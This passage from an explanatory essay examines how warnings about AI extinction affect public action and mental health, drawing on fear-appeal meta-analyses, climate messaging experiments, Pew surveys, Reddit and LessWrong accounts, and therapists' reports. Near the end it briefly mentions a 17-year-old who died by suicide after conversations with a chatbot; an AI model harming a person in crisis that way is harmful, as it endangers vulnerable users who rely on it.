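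A speaker who announces that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that nothing can stop it maximizes the threat and minimizes efficacy. Under the model, listeners will mostly try to manage their fear. Some will stop reading about AI. Others will decide that the speaker is a crank or has something to sell, so the message will leave them less convinced of the danger as well as less active. A few may keep the belief but become fatalists, convinced that nothing they do can change the outcome. Fatalism can be restful because it gives people a reason to stop worrying about what to do.

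Few real warnings are that bleak. The same warning can also affect two people differently, because efficacy depends partly on who is reading. An alignment researcher who reads that every current method will fail can try to invent another one, but her father, a retired bus driver, can't. This may be one reason Yudkowsky's 2022 post energized some readers and demoralized others.

### How well the model has held up

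Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations toward what they recommended. A typical person who saw the frightening message was therefore closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

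Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when they did neither. This supports a weak version of the model, in which efficacy makes fear more persuasive, but contradicts a stronger version, in which frightening people without mentioning efficacy makes them less likely to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

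The finding does not support the conclusion that advocates can safely frighten people without giving them anything to do. The researchers defined fear appeals as messages about the harm that will come to people who do not follow the recommendations, so a fear appeal always recommends something, even if it doesn't say that the action works. A leaflet that tells women to have a mammogram because breast cancer kills gives them something to do, and most readers will assume that it is worth doing. A leaflet that said breast cancer would kill them whatever they did would not count as a fear appeal.

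Some of the individual studies come a little closer to testing despairing messages, because they compared low-efficacy and high-efficacy versions of a message. In Wong and Cappella (2009), which had about 280 people for each version, the frightening message had an effect of −0.01 when efficacy was low and 0.81 when it was high. Self and Rogers (1990) found effects of −0.55 and 0.64, which suggests that the low-efficacy version backfired, but the study had only 42 people for each version. Wurtele and Maddux (1987), however, found an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and 1.22 with the fullest one. Small studies often produce erratic results like these, so the averages are a better guide.

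The averages may also reflect other differences between the studies. Those that included efficacy statements may, for example, have recommended easier actions. The meta-analysis shows that messages without efficacy statements worked less well, but it cannot show that people without a sense of efficacy turn to managing their fear, because only 71 of the 248 samples measured how afraid people were.

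Highly frightening messages were not reliably more persuasive than moderately frightening ones. In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). The interval includes both a useful gain and a harmful loss. Still, if the same holds for AI, an advocate who has already told people that everyone may die probably gains little by describing their children's deaths.

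Other researchers are more skeptical of fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reported negative effects in a 2013 meta-analysis, but Tannenbaum and colleagues cited the same analysis to support their view that efficacy statements help. The two sides therefore agree that people respond better when they also have something useful to do, but disagree about what fear does on its own.

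A more recent review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and encouraged people to look for information and recommend vaccines to others. Only one of the studies measured behavior. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a frightening appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

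### Gloomy and hopeful messages about the climate

Climate change resembles the danger from AI more closely than tetanus does, because one person's precautions can't remove it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 short texts and exercises in a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One text was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

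The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Participants also did a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any alternative tested, and was effective even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But people who read it completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

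This looks like what the extended parallel process model predicts, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suggested that people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against so large a problem. But the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may simply have wanted to finish the survey. Writing a letter to a child of the future also reduced tree planting, even though that exercise asked people to describe what they were doing about climate change and raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the exercises increased tree planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them.

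Tiredness is a less convincing explanation for the loss of policy support among doubters, because opposing a tax takes no more effort than supporting one. They may have been rejecting a message they found exaggerated. That would matter for AI, since many of the people advocates want to reach are doubters.

The climate results on sharing suggest that a message people are unusually willing to pass on can also be unusually bad at getting them to do anything harder. The more than 100 million views of Coxon's post therefore show that it caught people's attention, but not that it led them to act.

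Cheerful messages can also have drawbacks. Xu (2026), in *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse*, summarizes earlier climate research in which text and pictures about achievable solutions increased hope and support for policy. But messages about progress sometimes weakened motivation, because they either made the problem look solved or omitted who was responsible for solving it.

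Xu also analyzed 364,118 posts on Twitter, now X, from the weeks around annual campaigns such as Earth Day and Earth Hour. Compared with the month before, the share of posts with happy language rose by about 5 percentage points during the campaigns, while the share with words about taking action fell by about 11. This shows that a campaign can get people to sound happier without getting them to talk more about action. It does not prove that happiness made anyone less active, because different people may post on Earth Day and word counts don't show what the writers did afterward.

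Complacent hope and despair both discourage action. People see no reason to call a politician if they think either that engineers have the problem under control or that humanity is finished. They would have a reason to call if they came to believe that the outcome was still open and that calls could affect it.

Not all information about what people can do produces that second belief. Another climate tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behavior, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote the method. People who learn their footprint know how much they contribute to the problem, but not whether contributing less would make any difference.

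### Letters from the future

Mourning language often invites people to feel for those who will suffer later. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested a climate message that does the same. American parents of children aged 15 or younger read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which the public had supported strong climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Some parents read a formal report. The others read the same content in letters that an AI model wrote in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, whose name and age they had supplied.

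The trial kept the facts fixed and varied the emotion, which makes it more relevant to mourning language than most studies of fear. The letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. A letter from a parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger. The confidence intervals make an increase in policy support of more than about a fifth of a point, on a scale from 1 to 7, unlikely. The donation result is less conclusive, because the share of parents who donated could have risen by as much as 10 percentage points.

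An unplanned analysis offers a possible explanation. Parents who read a letter rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Parents who thought the good future was more likely also tended to support the policies more. The letters may therefore have made parents care more about 2050 but feel less confident that anyone could bring about the good future.

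The researchers' other estimates fit this idea. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for the policies. Empathy alone should then have raised support by:

0.63 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33

Support did not rise. In the model, aspects of the letter not captured by the psychological measures lowered support by 0.31 points, nearly canceling the gain through empathy. But Powdthavee and colleagues did not assign empathy at random, so people who favor climate policies may already be more empathetic, and raising their empathy may have no effect on their support.

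Uneven dropout is also a problem in the trial. After the usual quality checks, 2,422 parents remained, but the main analysis included only the 1,654 who opened both versions of the future. Of these, 659 had the report, 515 had the stranger's letter and 480 had the child's. If the groups started out roughly equal, the analysis lost about 18% of the report group, 36% of the stranger's letter group and 41% of the child's letter group. Some parents may have found the letters upsetting and looked away, as the extended parallel process model would predict, or just found them tiresome. Whatever the reason, the parents who remained in each group may have differed in more than what they read.

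Every parent in the analysis also saw a future in which things had gone well, so the letters were not despairing. A farewell to humanity offers no such alternative and could easily make survival seem even less likely.

### What AI warnings have done so far

Research on AI warnings mostly measures belief. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

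The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven bands, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighboring bands, so the median could not have risen by less than 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence in their answers rose more than anyone else's. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. Newcomers had more to learn from the arguments, so they had better reason to change their minds. But they were also less able to spot a weak argument, and an hour with a skilled speaker does not justify much extra confidence.

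Kestin and Soares wrote the study, so the speaker was helping to assess the effect of his own talk. They acknowledged that the audience was self-selected and that some people may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed.

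The study also did not test despair, since it did not compare a hopeful version of the talk with a hopeless one, and it did not measure what the audience did the following week. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. So a higher estimate of the danger did not make the audience lose interest in preventing it, at least while they were still in the room.

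Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment mainly to test whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make it sound human. They randomly assigned American adults to read one of five packets. Four described language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike wording. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. The final sample had 815 people, 97 of whom read the Doomsday packet.

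The humanlike wording made little or no difference to people's views on matters such as whether humans could lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet only to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all, and it changed them substantially. The claims in a text may therefore matter more than their wording, which would weaken advocates' hope that mourning language will persuade people when arguments have not. But replacing "exhibit patterns" with "behave" is a much smaller change than rewriting a forecast in the language of mourning, so mourning language could still have a larger effect. The Doomsday packet also called for "immediate, proactive measures", so its readers learned that something could be done.

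People who already know the subject seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read material about AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They liked an extract on alignment by Stuart Russell best. A single text should not change an expert's mind much, because she has probably seen its arguments before.

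### Why people accept the risk and do little

In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. Most of those who agreed have presumably never written to a politician about it. Agreement varies widely between groups. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in a 2024 survey agreed, compared with nearly everyone at Soares's talk.

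Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and the question did not ask voters to rank AI against rent or health care. A person can sincerely think that governments should deal with AI without seeing it as her own job. Others may have heard the argument without taking it in, as Bengio did when he first read Russell's book. A display of emotion might help people like this by showing them what the belief would mean if they took it seriously.

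Low efficacy is probably another reason. Suppose, for illustration, that one phone call to a legislator lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. The call makes the caller almost no safer, but if she counts all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, it saves about 80 lives on average. The same action can seem pointless or extremely worthwhile depending on whose lives she is thinking about. Most people do not reason like this, and they can neither check the one in a hundred million nor see anything happen after they call.

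The climate tournament suggests that people will make an effort when they can see what it achieves. About half of participants completed all eight pages of a boring task, though their only reward was knowing that each page would plant a tree. The task took minutes and they were already sitting at a screen, so it demanded much less than political campaigning does. It also had an unusually clear link between action and result, and nobody campaigning about AI can offer anything like it.

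These explanations call for different responses. People who have never taken the danger seriously may need a more vivid warning. People who take it seriously but feel powerless need a reason to think their help would matter, and a more vivid warning could make them feel worse. People who avoid the subject because it frightens them may not listen to either message. Despairing language could help with the first group, but there is little reason to expect it to help with the other two.

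### Whether Coxon left people with nothing to do

Two days after Coxon's posts appeared, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he had not answered the most important question. A friend who reports on arts and culture had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and she found nothing in his posts to pass on. She thought he was more likely to cause anxiety than change. He had not named a project to shut down, a leader who should resign or a law to pass, and he had offered no emails or screenshots as proof. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the resulting fear to lead to terrible policy.

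Forlini was asking for both proof and something to do, and the two would have helped different people. Leaked emails about a specific failure would have made Coxon's accusations easier to believe, and a regulator could have acted on them, but an arts reporter still would not have known what to do.

Coxon also offered more than this criticism suggests. He had urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions, which they could do the same day. In terms of the extended parallel process model, he gave his former colleagues both a threat and an action to take, but he gave ordinary readers little beyond the threat.

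It is reasonable to give a warning before having a solution. A tenant who smells gas should tell her neighbors even if she can't repair a boiler. But if she knows the gas company's number, she should give it to them. Coxon could have added a post for the general public that named one demand and suggested that readers put it to their representatives. Other people on social media did tell readers to call their legislators, and callers could have mentioned Senator Sanders's bill.

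Such a post might not have achieved much. A claim that a vaccine works can cite trials, but nobody knows how many phone calls it takes to change AI policy. Coxon could honestly have written that calls sometimes influence politicians, but not that they would work.

There is no good evidence that Coxon's posts did more harm than good. Forlini gave no data on readers' anxiety, and she rejected the view that he had done net harm. She thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak out, because they would not feel they had to prove everything first. Detailed proof might have persuaded regulators, but it might also have set a standard that his more nervous colleagues could not meet.

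### How far findings on health and climate carry over

The health research transfers least well to warnings about AI extinction. A tetanus shot protects the person who gets it, whatever her neighbors do. An individual has no comparable protection against superintelligence, and she can influence whether anyone builds it only through companies, legislatures and foreign governments. People who hear about AI extinction may therefore start with a much lower sense of efficacy than people who hear about tetanus, and an advocate's reassurance may do less to raise it. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated (an effect size of 0.43), than for repeated ones (0.21), which political campaigning more closely resembles.

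Climate change is a better comparison because it also requires collective action, but the audiences differ. Participants in the tournament started with an average belief in climate change of about 86 on a 0-to-100 scale, and far fewer people are that sure AI could cause extinction. The less convinced participants, whose support for climate policy fell after the gloomy message, may therefore be a better guide to how the public would respond to gloom about AI. They could also be a poor guide, because doubt about climate change often goes with a political identity, and doubt about AI extinction doesn't yet follow political lines as closely.

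Climate campaigners can truthfully say that every bit helps, because half a degree less warming is worth having even if governments miss their targets. AI extinction either happens or it doesn't. Advocates can still say that every bit of effort improves the odds, as Yudkowsky's log odds were meant to show, but nobody will ever see the improvement. People may find it harder to keep working for a slightly better chance of survival than for slightly less warming.

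Most of these experiments also measured people's reactions to one short message, usually within the hour. Someone who follows AI news may read despairing posts every day for years. She could get used to them, or they could wear her down, and a 15-minute study cannot show which.

People respond better to a threat when they also believe they can do something about it. This finding is the most likely to carry over to warnings about AI extinction, because it appears across many health topics and doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. The prediction that despair makes people passive is plausible but much less certain, because none of the experiments told people their situation was hopeless.

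Testing that prediction for AI would not be difficult. Researchers could write four versions of the same warning, all giving a 10% chance of extinction. Two would use plain language and two would use mourning language, and one of each pair would name something the reader could do. With about 400 readers per version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. That is about the size of the difference between health messages with and without efficacy statements. A month later, they could ask readers whether they had contacted a politician or stopped reading about AI.

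## Distress among anxious and young listeners

Some people who believe AI may kill everyone lose sleep, skip lectures or stop saving for retirement. How many do so is unclear, because the large surveys cover concern about AI in general, and most evidence on fear of extinction comes from therapists and from frightened people who chose to write about it.

### How worried young adults are

CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (September 2026) reported that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 29% in 2022. The figures come from the Pew Research Center, which has asked American adults the same question every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed in late June. The table gives the percentage in each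 age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and did not mention extinction. Its results therefore don't distinguish people who are tired of arguing with customer service chatbots from people who lie awake imagining the end of the world. Coxon's posts cannot explain any of the rise, because Pew finished its survey more than two months before he resigned.

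Earlier warnings may have contributed to the concern, which jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and Hinton and Bengio went public with their fears. Since then, concern has risen by another 13 points among adults under 30 but fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups could read the same warnings, so something else is probably worrying younger adults, although they may see more of the warnings online.

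Jobs are a likely source of young people's worry about AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase in any age group. An earlier Pew survey, from February 2026, also suggests that many young people were worried about something other than extinction. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 37% thought it would have a negative effect on them personally. So at least 11% expected harm to society without predicting harm to themselves, which is hard to reconcile with expecting everyone to die.

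Other figures are less reliable. Boston 25 News' *Survey* reported that about one in four Americans name AI as a source of anxiety, but the number comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times stated that 29% of adults feel anxious about AI and 18% feel intense fear, without naming the research. None of these surveys separates fear of extinction from fear about work. To do that, researchers would have to ask people how often they think about each, and then ask about their sleep and mood.

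### Panic after reading the experts

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 2,428 posts made between 2023 and 2025 on Reddit, a discussion site. The posts came from two communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The researchers used language models to assign each post a main theme. The counts by theme add up to only 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected. Of those 1,185, 146 (12%) were mainly about misaligned AI or threats to humanity's existence.

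Zhu and colleagues also used a program to estimate the emotions in the posts. Posts about losing control, including most of those about extinction, showed more fear, while posts about compulsive chatbot use showed more sadness and disgust.

One younger user posted about being "genuinely terrified" after following experts' commentary on alignment and extinction. The thought of systems vastly better than humans made this person question their own existence and panic about dying young. They also feared for their family and found the fear exhausting. The user attributed this distress to the warnings, and people are often right about what has upset them, but the post doesn't show how anxious they already were.

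The researchers went further, writing that for some users, particularly younger ones, exposure to speculation about AI risk is "sufficient to trigger panic, hopelessness, and identity-level distress". Their data can't support a claim this strong. Reddit does not give users' ages, so they could not compare younger users with older ones. They also acknowledged that they could not tell whether AI had caused people's distress or amplified problems they already had. And because they chose communities devoted to harm, they would have missed anyone who read the same experts and was not distressed.

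### What therapists hear

After Coxon's resignation, reporters asked therapists whether their clients were worried about AI, and many said yes. Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about it. Justin Matthews thought much of this came from uncertainty about jobs. He said predictions of human extinction can also lead to anticipatory anxiety, in which a person is too caught up in catastrophic what-ifs to be present with friends and family. This differs from anticipatory grief because the anxious person is still asking whether the loss will happen.

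Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, said she had never seen an existential threat like AI in more than 17 years of practice. Most of her clients are successful technology workers who worry about their careers as well as the future of humanity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked a group of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients brought up existential worries about AI, and about half said yes.

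That may sound like an epidemic, but it could happen even if very few clients had such worries. Suppose that each psychologist sees 25 clients and that each client independently has a 2.7% chance of raising the subject. The chance that at least one of the 25 does so is:

1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50

Half of the psychologists would then say yes, although only about one client in 37 had mentioned it. The true share of clients could be much higher, since Wood's question did not distinguish a psychologist with one such client from one with ten.

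One woman interviewed for the same article, a 32-year-old mother of three small children in New Hampshire, thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her whatever else she is doing. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes her feel that she will somehow be safe from a danger if she keeps thinking about it. A warning that nobody can disprove is especially hard for someone like her to stop thinking about, because there is always another scenario to check.

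But she had worries besides extinction. She had just learned that people were using AI image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which alone might well keep a mother of three awake.

In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares AI anxiety to depression over climate change. She describes people who feel that things are "deeply amiss" but that action may be futile, so their depression becomes diffuse.

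### Growing up with short timelines

Young people who follow AI research closely have described their distress in much more detail. Mahajan (2025) published *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* on LessWrong in December 2025, a few weeks before his 20th birthday. He wrote that for many months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because he did not want the world containing it to end. He wondered whether his youngest cousin would get to finish high school. He had stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time.

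He kept working while he grieved. He spent most of his time in the research building, wrote thousands of lines of code a week and gave a talk on AI progress to some first-year students. Earlier in the essay, warnings about AI had distressed him, and now he was giving them to others. When he paused for questions, the students sat in stunned silence, and he worried that he had frightened them without offering many solutions.

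Readers replied with their own stories. A 15-year-old did not know whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years, and wasn't sure high school would be normal. A 21-year-old in the last year of a computer science degree had spent much of a semester in an "existential-depressive cycle" and tried to escape it through romance, which led to a miserable Christmas. A 24-year-old software engineer had given up planning for their thirties and now worked on whatever seemed interesting.

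The reader with the longest breakdown was 21 when they came across Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay that lists reasons to expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone. They spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night and imagining AI tearing away everyone they loved. At 24 they were working in AI safety research and felt much calmer, although they still took the danger seriously. Another reader, who had thought for three years that the world would end, said that therapy and a loving partner had helped. These recoveries are encouraging, but people who have recovered are probably more willing to write a comment than people who are still struggling.

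Some people who accepted the danger were still happy. One reader, also about to turn 20, thought that huge numbers of people would probably die but that some would survive, and was mostly thrilled to be alive at such a time. Mahajan was surprised that others found his essay so bleak. He replied that he felt "pretty happy most days", although he grieved more than most people. He thought psychological pain was an unnecessary reaction to the situation, but a reasonable one in moderation.

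Like the Reddit user, he often feared for his family. A father in his fifties who commented on the essay was calm about his own death but heartbroken for his children in middle school, because he expected them to have no chance of a happy life. People can argue about humanity in the abstract for hours and still find it unbearable to think that their own child won't grow up.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

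Frightened people may read about extinction because they are already anxious. The reader who burned out after "AGI Ruin" admitted to having a naturally low threshold for fear and existential dread. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 20% of a population is anxious, and that 30% of anxious people read about AI extinction but only 10% of everyone else does. Suppose also that reading about it has no effect on anyone. The share of readers who are anxious is then:

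(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 43%

About 16% of people who don't read about extinction are anxious. A researcher who surveyed both readers and non-readers once would find that readers were more than twice as likely to be anxious, and might wrongly conclude that the warnings had caused the anxiety. Anxiety and reading can also reinforce each other, as when a worried person reads something that makes her more worried and then looks for more.

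Distress about AI is also hard to separate from other troubles. Mahajan suspected that some of what he felt came from parts of his life unrelated to AI, and from having few people nearby who took the subject seriously. The student who had the miserable Christmas recognized the usual angst of being young in their own distress. A third reader's depression coincided with a breakup.

Therapists mostly hear worries about work. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI* reported that Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist in New York, hears most often from clients who fear becoming useless. Clients of Mary Alvord, a psychologist near Washington, mentioned privacy, lost jobs and cheating students as well as human obsolescence, according to Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*. Even after Hubinger's estimate went viral, Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's annual AI Index, thought most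 distress about AI concerned more immediate problems, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Fear of losing a job and fear of extinction are also hard to tell apart for the person feeling them. Someone who says AI will leave her with no future may mean that she will be unemployed or dead. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had asked AI researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. A teenager who heard those answers could despair even if she knew nothing about the alignment problem.

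Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time. If they had recorded several thousand people's sleep and mood in August 2026, they could have asked in late September who had seen Coxon's posts and compared the changes in those who had with the changes in those who hadn't. The two groups would still differ in other ways, but the researchers would know how anxious each person had been beforehand. An experiment would give a clearer answer, although it would be hard to justify assigning anxious teenagers to read farewells to humanity for a month.

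### Earlier fears of nuclear war and climate change

Two earlier dangers also led researchers to ask whether a whole generation was growing up in dread, and their findings show how such evidence can mislead.

In 1982, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack published a well-known survey of nuclear fears among 1,151 American students, many of whom said that the nuclear threat affected how they thought about the future. Critics objected that the students were not a random sample and that the questions were leading. One question asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, which gave students little chance to say that they never thought about the subject.

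The University of Michigan's annual survey of high school seniors was more reliable, because it used a national sample and repeated the same questions. The share of seniors who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982. Roughly a third agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes. These figures are better evidence than anything available on fear of AI extinction, since the survey asked about the catastrophe itself. But they show only that teenagers were worried, and a teenager can worry often without becoming ill or failing at school.

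The child psychiatrist Robert Coles, who had interviewed children for decades, doubted that nuclear fear was as widespread as the early studies implied. He found that the children who dwelt on it tended to have well-off parents who were active in the antinuclear movement. If he was right, the few children who lived in dread may have learned it from adults. The young people who wrote about their distress on LessWrong had joined a community that often talks about extinction, so they probably aren't typical of their age group either.

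In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a much larger study of worry about climate change, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. It found that 59% were very or extremely worried and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, for example by affecting their sleep or concentration. Three-quarters agreed that the future was frightening, 56% that humanity was doomed, and 39% that they were hesitant to have children.

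The survey had weaknesses that a repeat about AI would share. Hickman and colleagues recruited people through an online panel, which may not represent young people in general. They gave participants a list of bleak statements to accept or reject, and it takes much less conviction to accept "humanity is doomed" than to say it unprompted. They ran the survey during a pandemic, but did not use a clinical test of anxiety or measure how worried participants were about other things. Participants who thought governments were failing on climate tended to be more distressed, but a single survey can't show whether the failure caused the distress or unhappy people judge governments more harshly.

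The 59% from this survey and Pew's 55% do not show that young people are almost as distressed about AI as about the climate, because a person who is "more concerned than excited" about AI may not be very concerned at all. Nearly four in ten participants in the climate survey also had doubts about having children, but nobody seems to have a comparable figure for AI.

In *The Curse of Climate Anxiety*, clinical social worker Alysha Tagert argues that scientists' worst-case scenarios reached classrooms and news feeds as predictions, leaving young people anxious and paralyzed. She gives no figures, and her claim about paralysis is too sweeping. In the international climate experiment, the gloomy message made people do less of a tedious task but also made them more willing to share information.

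She is more persuasive when she writes that young people may feel betrayed when scientists revise a frightening scenario. AI advocates who say that everyone will almost certainly die by 2030 are taking the same risk. If they are wrong, a listener who dropped out of college at 19 because of that claim might be glad to be alive and still have good reason to be furious.

### Whether doom talk makes people give up

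In 2023 a Twitter user posted messages from an online chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. One member described "months of grief", and another described six months of panic "to save my family". Someone else was having trouble sleeping, eating and focusing. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reported the responses of LeCun and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google.

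LeCun accepted that fear can focus people's energy on solving a problem, but he thought prophecies of AI doom did the opposite by convincing people that there was no solution. "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate," he wrote. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people who were so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Both men compared the movement to an apocalyptic cult.

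The messages support LeCun's claim about distress, although a critic of the movement selected them. They are poor evidence that people had given up. The people who wrote them had joined a group that campaigns for a pause, and a person who spends six months in a panic trying to save her family hasn't stopped trying. Another member reassured the others that experts are wrong all the time. LeCun also complained that some frightened people demanded radical and impractical regulation. He may be right about the regulation, but people who demand it are not passively awaiting their fate.

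The accounts from LessWrong are similarly mixed. The student with the miserable Christmas felt far less motivated than Mahajan, who grieved and worked until he couldn't string a sentence together. The reaction LeCun described does happen to some people, but neither he nor anyone else has shown how common it is, or that more people react this way than begin to act.

Chollet's example is more troubling because the harm could last for decades. Whether it makes sense for someone to stop saving for retirement depends on how likely she thinks AI is to kill her before she retires. If the chance is 10%, her savings are worth 90% of what they would otherwise be worth to her. If it is 50%, they are worth half, and she should probably still put something aside, since poverty in old age is much worse than a few missed vacations in her thirties. Saving nothing would make sense only if she were nearly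 certain of doom, and that is the forecast with the least support among researchers.

But Chollet observed that other people stop saving because they expect AI to bring a paradise of abundance within the same 10 to 20 years. They face the same poverty if they are wrong. Both groups are too confident that ordinary life will soon end, and optimistic salespeople can encourage that confidence as easily as gloomy advocates can.

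Calling the movement a cult adds little to this, since a patient's despair cannot show that her diagnosis is mistaken.

### Violence and self-harm

People sometimes cite acts of violence as evidence that talk of extinction can be dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and in a separate attack someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had supported a data center. Qureshi, summarizing her interview with Sun, presented both attacks as part of a populist backlash against AI, which also draws on anger about jobs and corporate power. According to the charging documents, the suspect in the attack on Altman's house had written a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated violence against AI executives. If that description is accurate, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive. One case cannot show how often such fear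 leads to violence, or whether any particular advocate's warning contributed to it. The shooting is weaker evidence, because people oppose data centers for many reasons unrelated to extinction.

Most reports linking AI to suicide concern what a chatbot told someone in crisis. Zhu and colleagues mention a 17-year-old who died by suicide in June 2025 after conversations with a chatbot, and several families have brought wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases should not be counted among the effects of warnings about extinction.

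## What advocates owe the people who listen

Nobody can warn millions of people about extinction without upsetting some of them, so an advocate has not done wrong just because a listener loses sleep. Her obligations to her listeners depend on how much harm she can foresee, how much she controls the message and its setting, and whether she can put things right afterward. A researcher interviewed on national television is in a very different position from someone who makes videos for teenagers or a student organizer whose 17-year-old member can't sleep. Broadcasters, journalists and doctors also have to deliver frightening news, and advocates can borrow some of their methods.

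### A researcher on national television

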